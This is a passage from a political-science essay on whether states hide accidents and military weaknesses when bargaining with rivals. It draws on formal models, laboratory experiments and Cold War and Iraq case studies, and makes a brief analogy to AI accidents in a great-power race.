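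The article also led to an exchange with two other scholars, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). The title refers to the risk that technology will spread, which is separate from the danger that a rival will find a countermeasure. Accidents carry a similar risk, since a public account of one reaches every potential enemy and may teach them how to cause the same failure.

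### When the secret is a weakness

Green and Long write about secret strengths, but their two variables, uniqueness and responsiveness, can be adapted to secret weaknesses. Uniqueness then means how few substitutes the state has for what it lost. A state that loses one of twenty similar radar stations can admit it without much risk, while a state that loses its only early-warning system has much more reason to hide the loss. Responsiveness means whether the rival can take advantage of the loss before the state repairs it.

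A weakness may be easier to exploit than a strength is to counter. A rival may need years of engineering to defeat a submarine-tracking system, but it may be able to exploit a gap in a country's defences with forces it already has. Revealing a secret weapon may also deter a rival, while revealing a weakness usually does not. A state that reveals a weakness therefore has to gain something else, such as repairs by an ally, money or a warning that prevents a dangerous misunderstanding. Without such a gain, the trade-off that Green and Long describe largely disappears and secrecy is the obvious choice.

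Whether a state can hide a weakness depends on what its rival usually sees. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who described advanced weapons as "black boxes" in peacetime because outsiders cannot easily judge how well they work. A broken system may therefore look the same as a working one. But Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that states sometimes have to demonstrate their capabilities because military strength is so hard to judge. If a state demonstrates a weapon every year and an accident prevents the next demonstration, its rival will notice the gap.

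### A weakness that will soon pass

So far, the invented accident example has given no date for B's recovery. Suppose instead that B will recover next year and both sides know it. The figures below extend that example.

The disputed thing now brings benefits every year, and both states value each year's benefits at 0.9 times the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9). If the whole stream of benefits is worth 1, this year's benefits are worth 0.1 and those of all later years together are worth 0.9. A war decides who receives the benefits from then on.

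With the same odds and costs of war as before, attacking is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A this year and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 next year. Assume that B makes the offers, so that once it has recovered it can hold A to 0.4. The most B can do to prevent an attack is to give up everything this year, which leaves A with:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

This is less than 0.6, so A attacks if B discloses the accident. A disabled B expects only 0.2 from war, so it would promise A better terms in later years to avoid war, but the commitment problem means A can't rely on that promise.

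Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* is the standard treatment of the general case. Bargaining can break down when power is about to shift so far and fast that the state losing its advantage would gain more by fighting now than by accepting the most its rival can give it today and credibly promise for later.

The result depends on how the two sides will bargain after B recovers. A would accept peace if it could count on about 0.56 in later years, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.56 is just over 0.6. It would still attack if it expected an equal split. An ally could also prevent the war. If its help cut A's chance of winning this year from 70 to 56 percent, attacking would be worth only 0.46 to A, which B could match.

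A gradual recovery is safer than a sudden one. Suppose A's chance of winning falls by four percentage points a year, so that B takes five years to recover fully. If B gives up everything in the first year, its offer is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.604 to A, which is just enough to prevent an attack. The same method works in each later year. If the recovery took four equal steps instead of five, the first offer would be worth 0.595 and A would attack.

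Now suppose B hides the accident and A thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that it happened. Attacking is worth 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 to A. B can match this by conceding 0.6 of this year's benefits, which leaves it with 0.58 overall. If A had known about the accident, B would have got 0.2. An intact B would have to make the same concession to avoid an attack. But if A thinks the chance of an accident is above 30 percent, B cannot prevent an attack even by conceding all of this year's benefits, and an intact B is in as much danger as a disabled one.

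In practice, A also needs time to prepare an attack. If B can restart its systems in two days and A would need a month to act, the weakness hardly matters. An accident is therefore most dangerous to disclose when the weakness it causes lasts long enough for a rival to exploit but will end suddenly.

### What to look for in the cases

Historical cases can only partly test these ideas, because the most successful secrets leave no public record. The record is also uneven and prone to sampling bias because most states conceal or exaggerate their power, according to a study of when to reveal secret capabilities republished by The Republic of Agora (2024). Even so, the bargaining explanation is weaker if governments also hide weaknesses that their rivals have already seen or could not have used. The conditions in the table matter most in combination, because even an invisible weakness gives a state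 little to bargain over if nobody can exploit it.

| Feature of the weakness | Concealment is likelier when | Disclosure is likelier when |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The rival cannot observe the loss | Wreckage, satellite images or a missed demonstration would reveal it |
| Exploitability | The state has no substitute and the rival has the means to act | Spare systems cover the loss, or the rival cannot use it |
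| Duration | The weakness will last long enough for the rival to act | The state can finish repairs before the rival could act |
| Outside help | Others cannot repair the damage or protect the state | An ally, or even the rival, can provide repairs, money or protection |

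## Experiments and statistics on bargaining with hidden strength

Experimenters can avoid the gaps in the historical record because they decide which players are weak and can count every false claim. They also remove most of the competing explanations for secrecy, since a student at a computer has no voters to fear and no intelligence sources to protect. If weak players still pretend to be strong, the hope of a better deal can produce this behaviour on its own.

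### Weak players who claim to be strong

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, ran an experiment that resembles the accident example. They anonymously paired 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, and had each pair divide 100 points. A computer randomly made each player strong or weak and told only that player. On average, half the players were strong in some sessions and a third in the others.

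Each player sent the other a message claiming to be strong or weak, or stayed silent. Both then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points, or walked out. If the demands totaled more than 100, or if either player walked out, the two fought. Fighting destroyed 30 points. A strong player facing a weak one got the remaining 70, while two players of equal strength got 35 each. Players changed partners at random after every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

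When half the players are strong, a strong player expects 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 70 = 52.5 points from fighting an unknown opponent. No division of 100 points gives two strong players that much each, so no procedure can guarantee peace, as in Fey and Ramsay's harder case. A weak player expects only 17.5 points from fighting and has good reason to look strong. If everyone told the truth and nobody walked out, a weak player would get at most 50 points from another weak player and 30 from a strong one. By falsely claiming strength, it could get 70 from another weak player and still get at least 30 from a strong one.

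Weak players admitted their weakness in only about 30 percent of these direct messages, whether strong players were common or rare. In the sessions with fewer strong players, weak players stayed silent in another 14 percent of their messages, so they falsely claimed strength in roughly 56 percent. Even so, a claim of strength in those sessions should have raised a rational reader's estimate of the chance that the sender was strong from 33 to about 40 percent, and an admission of weakness should have lowered it to about 21 percent.

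Strong players in the same sessions claimed to be weak in about 16 percent of their messages. This is poor evidence for the kind of feint Slantchev described, because a strong player who went on to demand 70 could expect the same payoff whatever they had said.

Weak players rarely followed a false claim with an aggressive demand. After claiming to be strong, they asked for 70 points only 15 percent of the time when half the players were strong, and 21 percent of the time when a third were. Nearly three quarters of all demands by weak players were for an even split. Weak players seem to have used the claim mainly to protect a moderate share, much as the disabled state does in the accident example.

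The messages seem to have had little effect on how often players settled. Pairs that could talk settled 57 percent of the time in the sessions with more strong players and 49 percent in the others. In the opening rounds, when nobody could send messages, the figures were 56 and 53 percent. Casella and colleagues treated those rounds as practice, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with Fearon's conclusion that cheap talk does not change the risk of war. Some weak players may have told the truth partly because an admission does no harm if the opponent ignores it.

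Strong players fought most often. Across all versions of the experiment, two weak players were 61 percentage points more likely to settle than two strong ones. Two strong players who fought got 35 points each, while an even split would have given them 50 each. They would have gained from knowing each other's true strength, but a claim of strength was poor evidence because so many weak players also claimed to be strong.

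### Admitting weakness to a mediator

In other rounds, players sent their messages privately to a mediator, which then proposed a division or refused to help. A refusal led to war. The mediator was either another participant or a computer following a rule that everyone could see.

| Share of players who are strong | Who receives the message | Weak players' messages that admit weakness | Pairs that settle |
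|---|---|---|---|
| One half | The opponent | 31% | 57% |
| One half | A human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| One half | A computer mediator | 57% | 55% |
| One third | The opponent | 30% | 49% |
| One third | A human mediator | 49% | 40% |
| One third | A computer mediator | 64% | 46% |

The computer's rule removed the reward for lying. When half the players were strong, it proposed an even split if both claimed to be weak. If only one claimed strength, it proposed 70 points for that player five times in eight, and an even split otherwise. If both claimed strength, it proposed an even split half the time and otherwise did not mediate.

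Suppose everyone else is honest and accepts the computer's proposals. A weak player who tells the truth expects 50 points against a weak opponent and 37.5 against a strong one, an average of 43.75. If they lie, they expect 62.5 and 25, which also average 43.75.

Admissions of weakness roughly doubled, but peace did not become more common. In theory, the computer could achieve settlements in 87.5 percent of pairs when half the players were strong, and in 78 percent when a third were. Part of the shortfall came from weak players who still claimed strength, which led the computer to refuse more often. When half the players were strong, honest strong players also rejected more than a third of the even splits they were offered. Fighting a weak opponent would have given them 70, but they could not tell whether their opponent was weak.

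Unlike an opponent, the computer kept messages secret and sometimes punished claims of strength, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Given how the others played, weak players would have earned the most with the computer by telling the truth and accepting its proposals, yet at least a fifth of their messages claimed strength. Almost two thirds of weak players, however, lost less than 5 percent of what the best strategy would have earned them.

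### How players interpret a challenge

A weak state can also try to look strong by acting boldly. In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) studied how players interpret such actions. Each of their 96 undergraduates received a secret number that raised or lowered their own payoff from fighting. This number is closer to resolve than to strength, because it did not affect the opponent's payoff from a fight.

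The first player could challenge the second or leave things as they were. If challenged, the second could give in or resist. If the second resisted, the first had to fight or back down. A first player who backed down lost 0.1 points in some sessions and 0.3 in others. After seeing a move, players guessed the opponent's secret number and earned more for accurate guesses.

The secret numbers averaged zero. If backing down carries a small penalty, the theory predicts that everyone will challenge, so the second player's guess should stay at zero after a challenge. If the penalty is large, only players prepared to fight should challenge, and the guess should rise to 0.94. The average guesses were 0.58 with the small penalty and 0.77 with the large one. Players correctly took the riskier challenge as a sign of greater resolve, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. Guessing above zero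 in the small-penalty case could still have been reasonable if less resolved players sometimes failed to challenge, because a challenge would then have been some evidence of resolve.

The first players also changed their guesses after meeting resistance, but the predicted difference between cheap and expensive sessions was not statistically significant. Tingley and Wang conclude that players revised their beliefs in the right direction but too cautiously.

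This kind of caution could matter after an accident. In the earlier example, a rival whose satellites detect nothing should lower its estimate that an accident has happened from 60 to 43 percent and make the smaller demand. If it lowered its estimate only half as much, to 51 percent, it would still make the larger demand, which an intact state refuses. Players who saw an expensive challenge changed their estimates about four fifths as much as the theory predicted. A rival that did the same would reach 46 percent, just low enough for it to make the smaller demand and keep the peace.

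Tingley and a co-author tested cheap talk, or costless verbal communication, in an experiment on deterrence and reputation. They concluded that it may matter in international relations, contrary to the view that costless statements are useless. This fits Fearon's caveat about repeated disputes.

Most of this evidence comes from individuals deciding alone, while governments decide in groups. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) varied group size and voting rules, and found that behaviour departed from the standard theoretical predictions. Their theory assumes that team members have largely the same interests, so it doesn't cover an official who caused an accident and wants to hide it from colleagues.

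### Hidden information when power is shifting

A state that expects to recover from an accident has both private information and a commitment problem. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed laboratory experiments to separate their effects. The commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict. When power was shifting, private information did not significantly change how often players fought. Quek also examined Japan's decision-making before the Pacific War to see whether the experimental results were realistic.

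This supports Powell's complaint that researchers had focused too much on information. If the result applies to states, a rival's fear of what a disabled state will demand after it recovers may be more dangerous than uncertainty about the damage. But a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, and the result is weak evidence about rivals whose relative power is stable. It also measures how often players fight, and a weak player may benefit from hiding its condition even if the number of fights stays the same.

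### From weak players to accidents

Casella and colleagues, like Tingley and Wang, assigned players a strength or resolve that stayed fixed for the whole round, so nobody began a round strong and then had an accident. In the mediation experiment, half or two thirds of the players were weak, which gave opponents good reason to doubt claims of strength. A rival that knows disabling accidents are rare has less reason to doubt such claims.

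Silence also works differently outside the laboratory. The experiment asked every player for a message at the same moment, and players chose to stay silent at most 14 percent of the time. A government that has had an accident may face no questions about it, so it can say nothing and leave its rival with an old impression of its strength. A laboratory player with a new partner can't rely on an earlier impression. This could explain why more than half of the weak players' direct messages were lies, even though Mearsheimer found few states bluffing about their strength.

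An experiment on accidents could start every player strong and give each a small chance of losing strength during the game. Players could then speak or say nothing, and opponents would occasionally see evidence of the damage. In some versions the lost strength could return after a few rounds, which would test whether players hide temporary weaknesses more often than permanent ones.

### A model of revealing secrets in a crisis

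Jensen and colleagues (2024) study when a state should reveal a secret military capability during a crisis in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They use a formal model with an aggressor and a defender. The study had no human players, so they deduce their findings from the model's assumptions and illustrate them with real and imagined crises.

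In the model, a state has three possible reasons to reveal a capability. A state that is much stronger than its rival realizes can show a new weapon instead of moving forces. When the two sides are about equal, a defender can do the same to make a reckless rival reconsider. A state that has performed badly in another war can reveal something new to offset the impression of weakness. Russian forces had done poorly in Ukraine, so Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to reveal more new capabilities than the United States.

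The last reason could apply to a state that cannot hide an accident. Whether or not it admits the failure, it might then test an impressive weapon to influence its rival's estimate of its strength. Jensen and colleagues also warn that intelligence agencies tend to inflate threats and assume the worst. If so, a rival may overestimate a damaged state even when that state has done nothing to mislead it.

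### What statistics can measure

Statistical studies of real disputes have to measure things that governments did not know at the time. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that rationalist explanations imply substantial limits on what we can know about war. The error term is the part of a statistical model that its measured factors don't explain. If both governments can count each other's tanks, they can account for the tanks when they bargain. If they still fight because of missing information, the cause is something at least one of them could not see, and researchers may not be able to see it either.

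Researchers can use a proxy for hidden strength, such as secret alliances that later became public. A secret ally makes a state stronger than its rival may realize. If states with secret allies fought more often than similar states without them, that would suggest hidden strength contributes to war. But a state may seek a secret ally because it already expects a war, and its rival may have discovered the alliance. The spread of an intelligence agency's estimates of a rival's forces would measure uncertainty more directly, but it would not show whether the rival had created that uncertainty on purpose.

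A hidden accident is even harder to find in a dataset of wars. In the accident example, when the rival thinks an accident unlikely, the disabled state gets better terms by keeping the accident secret, and no war takes place. To detect the effect, a researcher would need to know what the state conceded and estimate what it would have conceded if the rival had known about the accident.

### Secrets that leave no record

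Secrets that never come out can badly distort a count of cases. Suppose states have 100 accidents, disclose 40 and hide 60, and 20 of the hidden ones later become public. A researcher then knows of 60 accidents, 20 of which states hid. States appear to hide a third of their accidents, when they actually hide 60 percent. Concealment also appears to always fail, because every hidden accident in the sample eventually became public.

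Collecting more cases in the same way would not solve this problem, since the missing accidents are the ones governments hid best. Countries with open archives and inquisitive newspapers probably supply more of the known cases than secretive ones, and recent accidents may be underrepresented because the files are still closed. Researchers can still learn from a well-documented case why a government kept quiet and whether its rival was fooled, but they cannot use a count of known cases to estimate how often states hide accidents or how often they succeed.

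## Hidden weakness in weapons programmes: the Soviet Union and Iraq

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of long-range missiles that it had not built. In the late 1990s Iraq let other countries suspect it of keeping weapons that it had mostly destroyed. Both governments hid weaknesses that were eventually discovered, Iraq's because an invading army captured its officials and files. In 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad. This accident is the closest precedent for a serious AI accident during a race between two powers, because it involved the technology that both sides were competing to build.

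### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7. Two months later a version of the R-7 put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Khrushchev then began to describe a missile force that did not exist. In January 1959 he said that intercontinental missiles were in serial production, and that November he told journalists that a single factory had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He did not say how far those rockets could fly. Many Americans, including Senator John F. Kennedy, came to believe there was a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

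The R-7 was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. It needed an enormous launch pad and hours of preparation, and it burned liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep it fuelled. The Soviet Union built only four combat launch pads for it, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and could have fired a few more missiles from its test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. As late as June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers.

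Khrushchev was bargaining over Berlin throughout this period. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to a new status for West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. At his meeting with Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he set another deadline for the end of that year.

By then American satellites, which had returned their first film in August 1960, were photographing likely sites of Soviet missile bases. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. On 17 October Khrushchev told a party congress that he no longer insisted on the deadline. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

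This order of events makes it hard to measure how much Khrushchev lost through exposure. His retreat came before Gilpatric's speech, so the speech cannot have caused it, although the earlier leak through NATO units that Dafoe and colleagues describe may have. Khrushchev also had less need of a deadline after August, when the Berlin Wall stopped East Germans from leaving through the city. He did not get Western troops out of West Berlin, but the West accepted the wall.

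The boasts also harmed the Soviet Union in a way that Slantchev's and Trager's models predict, by persuading the United States to arm against a force that the Soviets did not have. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and early in 1961 he sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes.

### The R-16 explosion

The R-16 was supposed to give the Soviet Union the missile force it had boasted of. Its propellants could stay in the tanks for days, so crews could fire it at much shorter notice than the R-7. On 24 October 1960, engineers at Tyuratam were preparing the first R-16 for launch. They had found faults and were repairing them with the missile fully fuelled and scores of people working around it. An electrical error ignited the second-stage engine, which burned through the tanks below. At least 74 people died, and some counts reach 126. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin,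 commander of the Soviet missile forces, who had been sitting near the pad. The missile's chief designer survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and did not mention the other deaths. A Soviet magazine finally published an account in 1989.

Bargaining plausibly explains some of the secrecy. Americans were about to elect a president, and Khrushchev was waiting to reopen the Berlin question with the winner. If American officials had learned the truth, they would have known that the R-7's replacement was not ready, and they might have asked how many R-7s there were.

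Routine secrecy explains more of the silence. The Soviet government hid almost everything about Tyuratam, including its location and the names of its leading engineers. It also hid accidents that had no bearing on the military balance. When a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, burned to death in a ground test in March 1961, the government kept his death secret for 25 years. Officials also had their own reasons for silence, since Nedelin had ignored safety rules when the political leadership pressed for a quick launch.

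The secret did not last long abroad either. In December 1960 an Italian news agency reported that Nedelin and about 100 others had died in a rocket explosion. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers about it in 1961, though he got some details wrong. His account appeared in print in the West in 1965. For the next 24 years the air-crash story could deceive few people except Soviet citizens. By 1965 it also no longer hid a weakness, because the R-16 had flown successfully in February 1961 and entered service that autumn.

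The explosion therefore supports the bargaining explanation only weakly, even though it happened during a bluff about the same kind of weapon. Moscow would probably have hidden it even without the dispute over Berlin. The accident also did not affect missiles already in service. It delayed the next ones by a few months, so a rival could have gained from knowing about it only by acting within those months. American analysts exposed the bluff by counting launch sites, which they could have done without knowing about the R-16.

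### Why Iraq left its rivals in doubt

Iraq once had many of the weapons and programmes that others suspected it of still having. It used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and by January 1991 it was within a few years of building a nuclear weapon. The Gulf War, United Nations inspectors and Iraq's own secret destruction of stocks then removed most of its weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council had made Iraq's right to resume oil exports depend on disarmament, so the government had strong reasons to prove it had disarmed. It never did so convincingly, and in March 2003 the United States led an invasion.

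The Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, searched for Iraq's banned weapons after the 2003 invasion and questioned captured officials. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its 2004 report, the group concluded that Saddam Hussein's attempt to satisfy the UN so that it would lift sanctions conflicted with his wish for enemies, above all Iran, to think he might still have them. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and deterred the American-led coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. He compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm.

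Saddam gave a similar explanation. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) contains the records of 20 formal interviews and at least five informal conversations that FBI agents held with him in 2004. On 11 June he told one of them, George Piro, that Iraq could not risk looking weak to its enemies, especially Iran. He added that Iraq could have withstood another American strike, which he considered "less of a threat than exposing themselves to Iran", according to the record quoted in The Herald's *FBI notes*.

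### How much weight the Iranian motive deserves

Saddam's own testimony is less clear than that remark suggests. He and Piro were discussing a speech from June 2000, in which Saddam had said that Iraq would not disarm until the rest of the region did. When Piro had raised the same speech a month earlier, Saddam said only that he wanted the whole region to disarm, and asked for a copy so that he could clarify. He also insisted that Iraq had complied with the UN by 1998, which fits poorly with wanting people to think it had not. The emptywheel blog post *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) questions how investigators obtained his statements in the later conversation.

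Saddam's subordinates are also imperfect witnesses, because many feared prosecution, and Duelfer's team noticed them blaming people who were dead or had fled. Ali Hasan al-Majid, one of his closest advisers, said Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, though he wanted to avoid appearing weak.

Between 1998 and 2003, Iraqi leaders considered Iran a long-term danger but judged the immediate risk of attack to be low. The army's chief of staff expected to see any Iranian mobilization in time, and thought that Iran's ground forces were larger than Iraq's but no better. One senior official said that Saddam exaggerated the threat. Doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction did not stop Iran from firing more than 60 missiles at an Iranian opposition group's base in Iraq in April 2001. But Iraqi commanders expected a full Iranian invasion to overrun them after its first two waves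 unless they used such weapons. Saddam could reasonably have worried about Iran in the long term while feeling safe for the moment.

Several other motives could have produced the same behaviour:

- **Pride.** A former minister of higher education said that Saddam's ego prevented him from admitting that his weapons programme was ineffective.
- **Hopes of rebuilding.** Saddam wanted to revive his programmes once sanctions ended, so he had scientists and know-how to protect from inspectors. This was a remaining strength, even if a small one.
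- **Fear of punishment for past cheating.** Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq could not win either way. Further revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, and so did continued denial.
- **Poor control over subordinates.** Braut-Hegghammer adds that this made the dilemma worse. Saddam acknowledged to the FBI that some officials had at first been reluctant to open their files.

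Iraq had also made its honesty hard to prove. It had invented an elaborate cover story for its main biological weapons plant and did not admit to its offensive programme until 1995. It had also destroyed some weapons without UN supervision, which Saddam later acknowledged was a mistake. Its truthful denial in 2002 therefore sounded like its earlier false ones, and some of the evidence that might have supported it was gone.

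Iraqi leaders may themselves have been unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. RFE/RL reported that, according to Duelfer's inspectors, many senior officers did not know until late 2002. The Middle East Forum commentary *About Those Iraqi WMD* describes scientists who always told Saddam that the next wonder weapon was close, because they feared for their lives. This resembles Davis's model of a state that is badly informed about itself, except that here frightened subordinates made their leader think he was stronger than he was. When Saddam's son Qusay boasted in late 2002 that Iraq was ten times more powerful than in 1991, a minister, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, replied that it was 100 times weaker.

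Fear of Iran was probably a real motive, since it appears in several officials' accounts as well as Saddam's. It accounts well for the years of vague threats and partial cooperation, but less well for Iraq's failure to convince anyone in the last months before the war, when the government had readmitted inspectors and was openly denying that it had any banned weapons.

### When refusing inspection pays

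*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses Iraq as an example in a formal model of "deterrence by doubt". In the model, a big power, A, faces a small power, B, which starts without advanced weapons. B can pay to develop them, but the attempt may fail. B then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and A decides whether to attack.

A's leader may be one of three types, and B doesn't know which. A dove never attacks, a hawk always attacks, and an opportunist attacks only if B is unarmed. There is also a small chance that B is "crazy", meaning that it might do something like share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell whether B is crazy.

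In an example with invented numbers, an opportunist gains 1 by attacking state B if B is unarmed and loses 4 if B is armed, compared with leaving B alone. If q is the chance that B is armed, attacking is worth (1 − q) − 4q, or 1 − 5q, so the opportunist attacks when q is below 0.2. If q is 0.3, it holds back, even though B is unarmed seven times in ten. If q is 0.1, it attacks, and one time in ten it runs into weapons that would have deterred it if B had shown them.

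Baliga and Sjöström show that refusing to admit inspectors can leave B better or worse off, depending on how many opportunists are cautious and how many are bold. Cautious ones leave an unarmed B alone because it might be armed, but bold ones attack an armed B when they wrongly guess that it is unarmed. An armed B may still hesitate to reveal its weapons, because A might conclude that only a crazy government would do so, and attack it.

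Their more surprising result is that the big power, A, can also benefit from ambiguity about B's weapons. Suppose that 40 percent of A's possible leaders are doves, 40 percent are opportunists and 20 percent are hawks. If inspectors reveal everything, B faces a 60 percent risk of attack if it is unarmed and only 20 percent if it is armed, so it has good reason to arm. If A can't see what B has, the risk is the same either way. Weapons then help B only once a war has started, and it may decide they are not worth the price. Doves and hawks never prefer inspections, because they would ignore the findings and want B to stay unarmed. Opportunists want the information unless ambiguity makes B much less likely to arm. That happens when weapons are cheap enough that B would build them under inspections, but expensive enough that it might not if A couldn't see them.

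A can also send B a message. In one equilibrium, some opportunists send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, and B responds by trying to arm and showing any weapons it obtains. Doves and hawks send a conciliatory message to make B less likely to arm. If hawks are too common compared with doves, B suspects that the conciliatory message comes from a "false dove", and the equilibrium no longer holds.

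### Two enemies and one level of doubt

The basic model does not describe the 2003 war well. An opportunist that learned Iraq was unarmed would have attacked, and a hawk would have attacked anyway, so openness could not have saved Saddam in either case. For ambiguity to have caused the invasion, the United States must have been willing to attack an armed Iraq but not an unarmed one. Baliga and Sjöström briefly mention a leader like this, whom they call a "tough dove", who does not want to attack an unarmed state but fears what a crazy government might do with advanced weapons.

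Scholars disagree about whether this description fits. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into two schools. The security school argues that the Bush administration mainly feared the combination of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, which is the tough dove's fear. The hegemony school argues that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, proof that Iraq had disarmed might have made little difference.

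If the security school is right, Saddam had two enemies who reacted in opposite ways to the same doubt about his weapons, much like the country in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*. Suppose Iran is the opportunist in the example above, which attacks if q is below 0.2. Suppose also that the United States loses 2 by attacking an unarmed Iraq and gains 2 by disarming an armed one, so it attacks if q is above 0.5. Any shared estimate between 0.2 and 0.5 then deters both. If the attacks of 11 September 2001 raise the American gain from disarming an armed Iraq to 8, the American threshold falls to 0.2, and no estimate is both high enough to deter Iran and low enough to keep the United States from attacking.

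These figures are invented, but Saddam seems to have missed a change of this kind. Duelfer's team found that he did not appreciate how profoundly American attitudes had changed after the September 11 attacks. He believed that fear of casualties would stop the United States from invading, and expected at worst a bombing campaign like that of December 1998. He also could not easily have told Iran and the United States different things, because the UN's findings were public.

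### Exposure and invasion

| | Soviet missile force | R-16 explosion | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state hid | How few missiles it had | A failed launch and its deaths | That its weapons were mostly gone |
| From whom | The United States and its allies | Everyone, including Soviet citizens | Mainly Iran, by Saddam's account |
| Did the rival know? | Yes, by September 1961 | Partly, within about a year | The United States did not; what Iran believed is uncertain |
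| Negotiation at stake | Berlin | Berlin, though talks had paused | Sanctions and inspections |
| Other motives | Prestige at home and abroad | Routine secrecy and blame | Pride, hopes of rebuilding, fear of punishment |

Khrushchev's bluff collapsed because analysts could count launch pads in satellite photographs, but Iraq's lasted partly because no photograph could show that it had no hidden stockpile. A government can prove that it has a weapon by showing it, but to prove that it has none it needs records, witnesses and a reputation for honesty, which Iraq did not have enough of.

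The Soviet Union also had stronger forces behind its claims than Iraq did. When the United States learned how few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, it still faced Soviet bombers, and shorter-range missiles that could destroy Western European cities, so Khrushchev could drop his deadline and remain safe. Iraqi commanders knew they could not stop an American invasion.

Fear of a missile gap led American leaders to build more missiles, whereas in Iraq's case they went to war. Scholars writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argue that Washington attacked mainly to prevent suspected nuclear weapons from shifting the balance of power quickly and sharply in Iraq's favour. This is the commitment problem again, although the shift the United States feared was not under way. The scholars contrast their view with that of David Lake, who thinks the war shows that rationalist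 theories need more attention to how leaders actually reason. Saddam's misreading of the United States gives Lake's view some support.

The invasion of Iraq is a poor guide to the risks of hiding an accident, because the United States invaded over weapons that it was determined Iraq should not have. A state that hides the loss of a missile or a submarine leaves its rival believing that it still has forces the rival already tolerates.

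## Lost submarines in the Cold War

Losing one submarine from a large navy barely affects who would win a war. If the loss cut a state's chance of victory from 50 to 49.9 percent, the bargaining range in Fearon's $100 example would move by ten cents. A government gains little by hiding a weakness that small, and it may be embarrassed if someone else reports the loss first.

The details of a sinking can matter much more than the fact that it happened. A rival that knows where the wreck lies can try to salvage codes and weapons from it, and one that learns why the boat sank may discover a fault that other boats share. If the owner explains how it found the wreck, it may also reveal how it listens for enemy submarines.

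| | Thresher (US), 1963 | Scorpion (US), 1968 | K-129 (Soviet), 1968 | K-219 (Soviet), 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the owner announced the loss | The next day | Nine days after the boat was due in port | Never | The day it sank |
| What the owner hid | Sound recordings, wreck photographs, most testimony | The likeliest cause and the boat's last task | The whole event | Doubts about radioactivity and secret material left aboard |
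| What the rival knew | The loss | The loss | The loss and the wreck's position | The loss, which it watched |
| Negotiation at stake | A nuclear test ban | A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | None directly in 1968; détente by 1975 | The Reykjavik summit |
| Other motives for secrecy | Habit, protecting the hydrophones | Habit, avoiding pressure to retaliate | Habit, embarrassment at home | Embarrassment at home |

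### Thresher and Scorpion

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank on 10 April 1963 during a test dive 220 miles east of Cape Cod. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 shipyard workers. The Navy ordered an inquiry that day, declared the boat lost the next morning and later released the inquiry's main conclusion, that a pipe in the engine room had probably burst. The Navy could hardly have hidden the loss from so many families.

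The US Navy kept most of the evidence about the loss of the submarine Thresher secret for more than half a century. Bryant (2018), a retired submarine captain, argued that flooding was probably not the underlying cause, and pointed to the sounds that American hydrophones had recorded as Thresher sank. The Navy used the same kind of seabed listening equipment to track Soviet missile submarines, the capability that Green and Long's study focuses on. Publishing the recordings in 1963 would have shown the Soviet Union how much the Navy could hear.

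The U.S. Naval Institute (2020) reported that only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony were public. Witnesses had given some of the unreleased testimony in front of reporters. Bryant sued for the documents, and a federal judge ordered their release in 2020. According to NR-HA's list of the releases, the Navy published 647 photographs of the debris, taken in 1964, only at the end of 2021.

Bryant found no cover-up in the documents. The Independent's *Skipper* (2021) reported his conclusion that Navy procedures had failed to keep pace with new technology. He and other experts told Legion Magazine that senior officers had only wanted to keep operational details from adversaries. This is a plausible reason for the original secrecy, because the inquiry had found several weaknesses in Thresher's design, and other boats of the class probably shared them. A fault in a whole class of submarines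 could affect the military balance in a way that one sinking could not. But Soviet officials could have read about the open testimony in the newspapers in 1963, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991, so habit explains the later decades of secrecy better than rivalry does.

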